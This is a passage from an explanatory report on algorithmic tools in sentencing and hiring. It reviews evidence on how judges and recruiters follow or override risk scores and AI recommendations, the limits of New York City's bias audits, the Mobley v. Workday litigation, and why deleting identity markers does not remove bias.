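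The warning may do little. It mentions a possible bias but not its size, so a conscientious judge still wouldn't know how much to discount a score of 8. The direction of the bias can be uncertain too. PATTERN's general and violent scores, for example, err in opposite directions for Black people, so a judge who lowered both would make one of them less accurate.

The rule that a score may not determine the sentence is also hard to enforce. Virginia's results show that a recommendation can shift the incarceration rate by 6 percentage points among nearly identical people. Virginia designed its guidelines to have that influence, so its judges were not breaking any rule. If a COMPAS score had a similar effect in Wisconsin, it could not be detected from a single judgment, because a judge who relied on the score could nearly always find enough in the defendant's record to justify the sentence without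 it. The effect would be visible only across hundreds of cases, and an appeal court usually reviews one case at a time.

Discretion has a mixed record as a safeguard even without these problems. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most made override decisions no better than random ones. This is strong evidence against the assumption that judges generally know something important that the algorithm leaves out. The evidence applies less well to sentencing, because a judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter term than the score suggests may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that youth matters more.

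Whether discretion protects defendants depends on whom judges want to protect. In Virginia, judges used it to spare many young defendants. In Kentucky, they used it in ways that made a racial gap larger than it would have been had they followed the recommendations. A general instruction to use the score with caution allows both. A court could learn more by recording every override, along with the defendant's race, age and score, and comparing override rates across judges and within each judge's caseload.

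### A sentence predictor for defence lawyers

Defence lawyers could in principle use prediction to counter unequal treatment. Most US criminal cases end in a plea bargain, and a lawyer who knows the usual sentence for a similar case can tell when an offer is unusually harsh. The blog post *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) reprints an appeal from researchers seeking a partner office. The appeal describes what appears to be an early plan for a tool that would estimate the range of likely outcomes from the charge, the client's criminal history and other facts. The researchers expected the tool to help inexperienced lawyers most, and they planned to choose at random which public defenders got it first.

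*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers gave public defenders software that predicts sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not estimate its effect on sentences, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether such a tool would reduce disparity.

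A study by Abrams and colleagues, which combined a prediction quiz with extensive interviews, provides evidence about why professionals ignore algorithms. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would be worth the effort. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had about a case, even though its predictions were better than their intuition. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with US public defence practitioners, lists cost and restrictions set by the lawyers' own offices among the constraints on adopting AI.

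Abrams and colleagues add that the design of the software raised ethical questions that could reduce lawyers' trust. Past discrimination is one difficulty for any such tool. If Black defendants have received longer sentences than white defendants for the same conduct, a predictor that uses race will give a Black client's lawyer a more realistic forecast, but it will also make a discriminatory plea offer look normal. If the predictor leaves race out, the lawyer may see that the offer is harsh, but may also advise the client to reject it and risk a worse sentence at trial.

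## What recruiters do with algorithmic recommendations

Like judges, recruiters can disregard a recommendation, but they decide faster than judges and seldom have to give reasons. A biased tool does less harm if recruiters notice and correct the bias, but in experiments they mostly don't. In several field trials, however, using algorithms gave a chance to applicants whom recruiters would have passed over.

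### A biased recommender in the laboratory

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half low paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four had male names, and their names and club memberships signalled race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which helped the researchers identify inattentive participants.

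The first round had no AI recommendations. In the other three, the researchers set the recommendations themselves but presented them as an AI's. One round favoured neither group. Another had a moderate bias that either matched the rate at which three real models preferred white candidates or reversed that preference. In the remaining round, the bias was severe, and the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

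Participants who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to choose both members of one group and one of the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the white candidates and how often participants chose both white candidates.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
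| Even | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. They copied the bias of a moderately biased AI almost exactly, and that of a severely biased one slightly less closely. The study's headline figure, that people follow a biased AI up to 90% of the time, comes from the condition with severe bias and well-paid jobs. There, participants advanced about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias in favour of white candidates, the ratio was still only 0.71.

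The design made it easy to defer to the AI because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would choose a weaker candidate on an AI's advice. The participants also weren't hiring future colleagues. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, so some were probably not reading closely, though the researchers excluded those rounds. But hiring experience did not help predict who would follow the AI.

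People's opinions of the AI did not reliably predict their behaviour. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI severely favoured candidates of other races. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. They may have found the stereotypical bias easier to spot.

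Some randomly chosen participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair categories, in this case race and social status, and some employers use it in bias training. People who took it first favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more. The overall interaction between task order and job type was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was. Wilson and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the test made people follow the AI less, and people's scores did not help predict their choices. These results are weak evidence that bias training protects against a biased tool.

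### Human review as a safeguard

Guidance on hiring tools often calls for a "human in the loop", a person who can review or change the AI's decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In their experiment, reviewers who would have treated the groups equally without the AI's recommendations passed on most of its bias. This suggests that human review won't remove much bias if the reviewer sees the recommendation first and has no strong reason to prefer another candidate.

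Experienced recruiters also defer to algorithms. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studied a large company where an algorithm picked software engineers to interview. Screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice agreed with 60% of its picks, while those who knew agreed with 85%. This implies that knowing the choice changed their minds about 25 of every 40 candidates they would otherwise have rejected. The company was going to interview these candidates regardless, so the screeners had little reason to object and may have deferred more than they would in a real decision.

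Deferring to the algorithm was sensible in this case, because the screeners' ratings did not improve predictions of who would pass the interviews once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's ranking. But recruiters can rarely tell from individual recommendations whether their tool is like this one or the one in the laboratory.

An employer could ask recruiters to record their own judgment before they see the score. This would preserve an independent opinion but take more time. Neither study tested whether it leads to fairer final decisions.

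Human review can also make applicants feel better without making the decision fairer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the employer. If the manager simply agrees with the AI, applicants may trust the process more even though it is no fairer.

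### Algorithms that choose whom to interview

The company in Cowgill's study had trained its algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm used education, work history, skills and the wording of the résumé, but generally not names or demographic data. Over about a year, it scored roughly 40,000 applications for one software engineering job and flagged about 800 candidates with at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these candidates, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the rest went through the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

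Screeners chose about half of the flagged candidates without any help. They would have rejected another 30%, and the remaining 20% withdrew. Of the candidates whom only the algorithm favoured, 37% passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners favoured, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by lines of code added and deleted. This is a crude measure, although colleagues reviewed the code for quality.

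Cowgill reports that the algorithm led the company to hire more women, racial minorities, people without referrals and graduates of less prestigious colleges, and that the gains in quality came from these candidates. But the 2020 draft's section on differences between groups is empty, so the evidence on quality is much stronger than the evidence on race and sex.

According to Cowgill, an algorithm trained on biased decisions could correct them because the screeners were inconsistent. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40% of graduates from little-known colleges would pass an interview, compared with 20% of graduates from famous ones. If screeners interview 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, 16% of the first group and 12% of the second will get offers. An algorithm that predicts offers will then rank the first group higher, even though the screeners prefer the second. But if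 they interview only 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, 4% and 18% will get offers, and the algorithm will rank the second group higher, as the screeners do.

Cowgill also shows why an algorithm's weights can be misleading. A tool that marks inexperienced applicants down may still help them if recruiters mark them down further. An auditor who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the tool harmed these applicants.

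When recruiters almost never interview a certain kind of applicant, an algorithm can't learn how those applicants would perform unless someone gives them a chance. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed a résumé-screening algorithm that does this deliberately. It adds a bonus to an applicant's predicted chance of being hired, and the bonus is larger when the algorithm has seen fewer similar people. The later version, *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), sets the bonus at 1.96 standard errors, so applicants are ranked by the top of a range of plausible values:

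score = predicted chance + 1.96 × standard error

Suppose the firm has interviewed 400 people with a familiar background and hired 30% of them. The standard error is 2.3 points, and the score adds 1.96 standard errors to the hiring rate, so the next such applicant scores 34.5. The firm has interviewed only 16 people with an unfamiliar background and hired 25% of them. The standard error is 10.8 points, so the next such applicant scores about 46 and gets the interview. If the rate is still 25% after 400 interviews, the score will fall to about 29, and applicants with the familiar background will rank higher again.

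Li and colleagues tested this approach on past applications for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The exploring algorithm selected a more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters did, and its candidates were more likely to be hired. A conventional algorithm also improved the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Because this was a simulation rather than a randomised trial, the researchers had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, which is the selective labels problem. They also measured quality by whether candidates were hired, not by how well they worked.

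### AI assessment of women and men

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) ran two linked experiments on a real US vacancy for a web developer. In the first, they invited 726 applicants, about three-quarters of them men, to answer five interview questions in writing. They told a randomly chosen group that AI would assess the answers and the rest that a hiring team would. Among applicants told that a hiring team would assess them, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview, compared with 69% of women and 48% of men among those told that AI would.

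Women's share of completed applications was 22% when the hiring team evaluated applicants and 29% when AI did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Part of the difference came from men dropping out, but the qualifications of those who finished did not change noticeably. In a separate survey, women in the tech workforce expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain why more of them finished.

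In the second experiment, about 500 people who worked in tech, most of them with hiring experience, rated applicants from 0 to 100. When they saw first names, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when they did not see names. When they saw names along with the AI's scores, the gap was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. The AI gave women an average of 32 and men 30, also not a significant difference.

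Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI scores closed the gender gap, but the evidence is mixed. The change in the average gap could easily be chance (p = 0.22 after controls). The evidence is clearer near the top of the ratings (p = 0.02 at the 90th percentile), where employers choose whom to hire. Only 8% of ratings fell within 5 points of the AI's score, so the evaluators did not simply copy it. But the scores did affect their ratings, which averaged 56, compared with 73 among evaluators who saw no scores.

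The researchers combined the two experiments and estimated that using AI at both stages would raise women's share of applicants around the 90th percentile by 7.7 points, or 160%, which implies an increase from about 5% to 12.5%. They had no measure of the applicants' web development skills, so they couldn't tell whether this would improve the quality of hires.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) followed applicants' careers in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They had a widely used commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters assess 1,019 recorded interviews for three kinds of tech job. The AI, which read only the transcripts, scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 below (p = 0.08). The AI also scored underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.19 above white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14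 below. A shortlist based on the AI's scores would include over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates.

The AI's scores predicted applicants' employment success a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' judgments did. The researchers measured success by whether applicants had changed jobs, found work or reached a senior position. The difference suggests that the recruiters missed something useful, but these outcomes show whom other employers chose rather than who worked well. If those employers used similar software, the scores could predict their decisions without measuring ability. The AI may also have been too generous to women, the recruiters too harsh on them, or both.

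### AI that interviews but does not decide

In the largest of the field trials, an AI voice agent interviewed some of the applicants, but human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company on about 70,000 applications. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). After an initial screen, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with the AI, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two.

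The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to an AI or human interviewer. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. Because the last two figures are so close, new employees were about equally likely to stay for 30 days whoever had interviewed them. *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, from the newsletter Empiricrafting, also reports no significant difference in how many employees the company dismissed. The AI therefore seems to have helped recruiters find a larger number of suitable people without lowering the quality of hires.

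These results show that automation can change who is hired without giving recruiters a recommendation to follow. They are averages across all applicants, so we can't tell from them whether any group gained more than another.

### Why the findings differ

The laboratory and field results are compatible because a skewed tool can widen or narrow a gap, depending on how people decide without it, as with risk scores in court. Suppose that recruiters give 80% of the weight to a tool with a 5-point gap and the rest to their own judgment. Recruiters who had no gap of their own will end up with one of about 4 points, while those who had a 10-point gap in the same direction will see it fall to 6.

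In the laboratory, people showed no significant racial gap without AI, and the researchers had built a large one into the recommendations, so following them could only widen the gap. In the 2024 study by Avery and colleagues, the evaluators rated women lower and the tool did not, so the tool could reduce the gap. Cowgill's algorithm granted interviews by itself, and the interviewers did not know its role, so their later assessments were independent of it. Jabarian and Henkel's voice agent gave recruiters information but no recommendation.

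None of these field trials gave recruiters a tool known to be biased, so the evidence that a tool's bias would carry over into recruiters' decisions still comes mainly from laboratory studies.

### Applicants who drop out or never apply

A tool that scores women fairly is of limited use if women drop out before it assesses them. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for tech jobs to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those assigned a live online interview and 40% of those assigned a recorded interview with no interviewer present. Some of this drop reflects the effort any interview takes, but the recorded format also put off well-qualified applicants. In a follow-up experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and thought they faced more competition.

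Women were about as likely as men to click the link but 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. Whether AI or a person would assess the recording made little difference overall, and the researchers found no gender difference between the formats. The study therefore did not clearly replicate the earlier finding that women are more likely to finish when AI assesses them.

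The interview can also be a large obstacle. In the field experiments in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed it. Recruiters who saw the interview reports chose candidates whose résumés were weaker but whose skills the AI rated higher. This may help people whose résumés don't fully show their skills, but only if they have the time and patience for the interview.

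These studies include only people who applied, so they miss those who see that an employer uses AI and decide not to apply, and those who stop looking after software at several companies has rejected them. If such people come disproportionately from one group, an employer's selection rates could look equal while its applicant pool becomes less diverse. To measure this, researchers would need to randomly vary what job advertisements disclose about AI, or follow the same job seekers across many employers.

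## Audits, laws and lawsuits over hiring tools in use

Most of the experiments described so far tested general-purpose language models or tools built for research. Evidence about the commercial products employers use comes mainly from the bias audits that New York City has required since July 2023, and from lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday* in California. Neither has yet established how much these products discriminate.

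### What the auditor calculates

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or statistics to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

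The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the audit calculations. If a tool advances or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If a tool only scores them, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group. The auditor compares groups separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

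The table shows part of the city's own invented example, in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

| Comparison | Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| | Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Race or ethnicity | Hispanic | 28 | 18 | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| | Black | 32 | 16 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| | White | 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
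| Combined | Hispanic men | 16 | 12 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| | Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The required audit uses the median score as its cutoff, but few employers interview half of their applicants, so the audit can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the audit's impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the ratio at the real cutoff is 7% ÷ 13%, or 0.54.

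Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.33 if it publishes the figure, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold for impact ratios, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under these guidelines, agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio alone doesn't prove discrimination or rule it out.

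The rule ignores the number of applicants, so it is not a test of statistical significance. The city's second invented example, for a tool that selects applicants, shows this. The last column of the table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one shown.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Probability from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
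| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 | – |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 | 37% |

Native American women fall below the threshold, but one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Black men pass, although chance is a much less likely explanation for their gap. (The full table compares 13 groups with white men, so a single result of 1.4% is weaker evidence than it looks.)

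The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. If a tool advances 99% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.81, which passes, even though the tool rejects women 20 times as often as men. If it advances 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails.

### What an audit can miss

Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor need not examine age or disability. A tool with the disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found in language models could show no disparity in any calculation the city requires.

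Pooling data can also hide an employer's own gap. The city lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose 20 employers each contribute records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool advances 20% of both sexes at 19 of them, but 20% of men and 10% of women at the other. The pooled ratio is 0.975, and all 20 employers can post it, including the one whose own ratio is 0.5.

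*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how this works in practice. The team, which included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, some of which appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses. A plausible reason is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which would be legal, but applicants to one of these companies can't tell how much of the data came from that company.

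Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. If any of these audits combined several jobs, gaps that favored one group in some jobs and another group in others could have offset each other in the combined results.

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's selection example, that is about 51 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit the ratios for Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women. The report must still give the number of applicants in each group and their selection rates, so a reader could calculate the missing ratios, although they would be very imprecise.

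Missing demographic data is probably a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with unknown demographics than with known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the extremes. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would be between

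s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

In the city's example, the tool selected 555 of 1,181 women, and their selection rate was reported as 0.98 times that of men. This leaves out 250 applicants whose demographic category is unknown. If all 250 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.81, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.17, if it selected them all. For Native Americans, with 18 of 41 selected, the same calculation gives a range of 0.12 to 1.78.

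On this assumption, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the published audits. This is a worst case, because the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share would be 28%.

Employers that lack enough records can use test data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such audits show almost nothing about how a tool treats real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that even auditors who use real records can exclude certain time periods if they disclose it.

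### What the published audits report

Two studies of these audits seem to disagree about how often tools fall below the four-fifths threshold. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements in 13 reports. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

Much of the difference arises because the two studies counted different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations). If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8, as in the first study, and were spread randomly across audits, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one ratio that low. The second study also covered a longer period and many more audits.

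None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, Gerchick and colleagues found that a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some of these gaps probably arose by chance because the groups were small, but the audits don't contain enough information to determine how many.

More than half of the audits also reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one selected most often. Auditors had interpreted the definition differently. For instance, some left groups out when choosing the comparison group.

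Vendors and auditors sometimes make much stronger claims than these figures support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the audit's public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. An online dashboard for another vendor's tool marked every result green, although the audit relied entirely on test data. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm described a tool as having failed.

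A vendor's claim that its tool passed a bias audit is therefore best read as marketing until the vendor also publishes the number of applicants, the jobs, the cutoff and the amount of missing data. Even then, the vendor has probably chosen which results to publicise.

### Few audits and little enforcement

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The searches and follow-up emails to the companies turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

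The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Under the city's definition, an employer is covered only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 companies that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the law.

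The published audits may also be unusually favourable. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence against it, while the city's penalty for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), in which auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

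In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies.

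These figures say little about the worst offenders. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled. Employers that published nothing were not in the sample. The 17 problems concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and the data, and the city has not confirmed them as violations. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which itself sells these audits.)

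The city relies mostly on complaints, but few people can complain about a tool they don't know an employer used. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

The city told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the problems the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether it has reduced discrimination, and that conclusion still holds after the Comptroller's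 review.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can in principle obtain data that no public audit contains, because a court can order a company to hand it over. The most closely watched case is against Workday, whose software processes applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and was rejected for all of them. He alleges that the company's AI discriminates by race, age and disability.

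Workday argues that it sells software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue on an "agency" theory (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). Under this theory, Workday can be liable as the agent of employers that delegated part of their hiring to it.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. Four other applicants had submitted statements saying they too had applied for hundreds of jobs and employers had rejected them nearly every time, sometimes by automated email. The plaintiffs also allege that some of the software learns from a company's existing employees and can come to recommend fewer people from groups the employer disfavours.

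The judge did not find that any of this was true. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a standard close to plausibility, and its only direct effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. To win on disparate impact, they must eventually

- show a significant disparity against older applicants
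- identify the practice responsible
- show that the practice caused the disparity.

The judge reasoned that these questions have the same answer for everyone in the group, even if employers gave the software's recommendations different weight.

Most of the 2026 rulings concerned which claims could continue. On March 6, the court rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. It dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that the software could detect those conditions, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June, the judge ruled that Workday's California headquarters was enough to support claims under California law, and by early July she had refused to let the company immediately appeal on the age claims, according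 to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs then asked the court to certify nationwide classes, which would cover applicants who had not chosen to join. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), a radio station, reported the request in September. The proposed classes allege discrimination based on race, sex and disability as well as age.

Workday responded on November 10, 2026, with two filings that directly attack the plaintiffs' evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them. One opposes the nationwide classes, and the other asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The company argues that:

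- for the overwhelming majority of those people, there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others had produced contained no ages
- the expert declined to give an opinion on causation
- applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

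These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. But if the description of the expert's work is accurate, the plaintiffs have a serious problem with the age claim, because calculating an impact ratio for people over 40 requires knowing, or at least estimating, who is over 40.

It may be possible to work around the missing ages. The 2025 order cites an earlier case against Google, in which the court told the parties to determine how to use graduation dates as a proxy for age when deciding whom to notify. An expert could use the same proxy to estimate a disparity, but the estimate would be rough and would probably understate any gap, because some people graduate late and others leave the date off. With access to the software, researchers could also submit matched applications that differ only in graduation year, although the result might depend on how each employer had set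 up the tool.

Workday's comparison of employers is less persuasive than it first appears. If a feature reduced older applicants' chances of an interview from 10% to 8%, the effect would be large, but at least 90% of them would be rejected or hear nothing with or without it. Applicants' personal accounts of the two sets of employers would therefore look much the same.

The same reasoning weakens the plaintiffs' own stories. Even without any discrimination, someone with a 2% chance of success per application would have about a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A long run of rejections is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the software was responsible.

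The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually. Each would need to show a disparity visible only across thousands of applicants, probably with far less money for experts.

### Current law on hiring tools

Federal agencies are now less likely to help such plaintiffs. In 2023, the EEOC advised employers that they could be liable if AI screened out a protected group, and it later supported Mobley's position in court. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), AI guidance that the EEOC cited in the case has since been deleted. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims, as in the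 Workday case.

Several states have added their own rules. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. An applicant would presumably still have to prove discrimination, which is the difficulty in the Workday case.

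Lawmakers have had more trouble bringing broader laws into force. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The EU AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Employers may need to check which dates now apply to them.

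## Hiding identity and instructing the model to ignore it

The two simplest remedies for discrimination leave the model or formula unchanged. An employer or court can remove signs of identity from a file, or leave them in and tell the decision-maker to ignore them. Hiding identity usually leaves some proxies for it in place, and in one large trial it hurt minority applicants. Telling the decision-maker to ignore identity has nearly closed the gaps between groups in some tests but done little in others.

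### Why deleting names is not enough

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to run a hospital's appointments office, and 300 of the women and 20 of the men list netball on their résumés. Past recruiters preferred men. If the hospital deletes the names and trains a model on those recruiters' decisions, the model can still learn to give lower scores to applicants who list netball, because 94% of them are women.

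The employer can also delete hobbies without losing useful information, since netball has no bearing on the job. The nursing qualification is a harder case. It also reveals sex (80% of the people who have it are women), but suppose that 60% of the nurses would do the job well, compared with 30% of the other applicants. If the employer interviews the 500 nurses, it will meet 300 good candidates. If it deletes the qualification and picks 500 applicants at random, it will meet about 188, and women's share of the interviews will fall from 80% to 50%.

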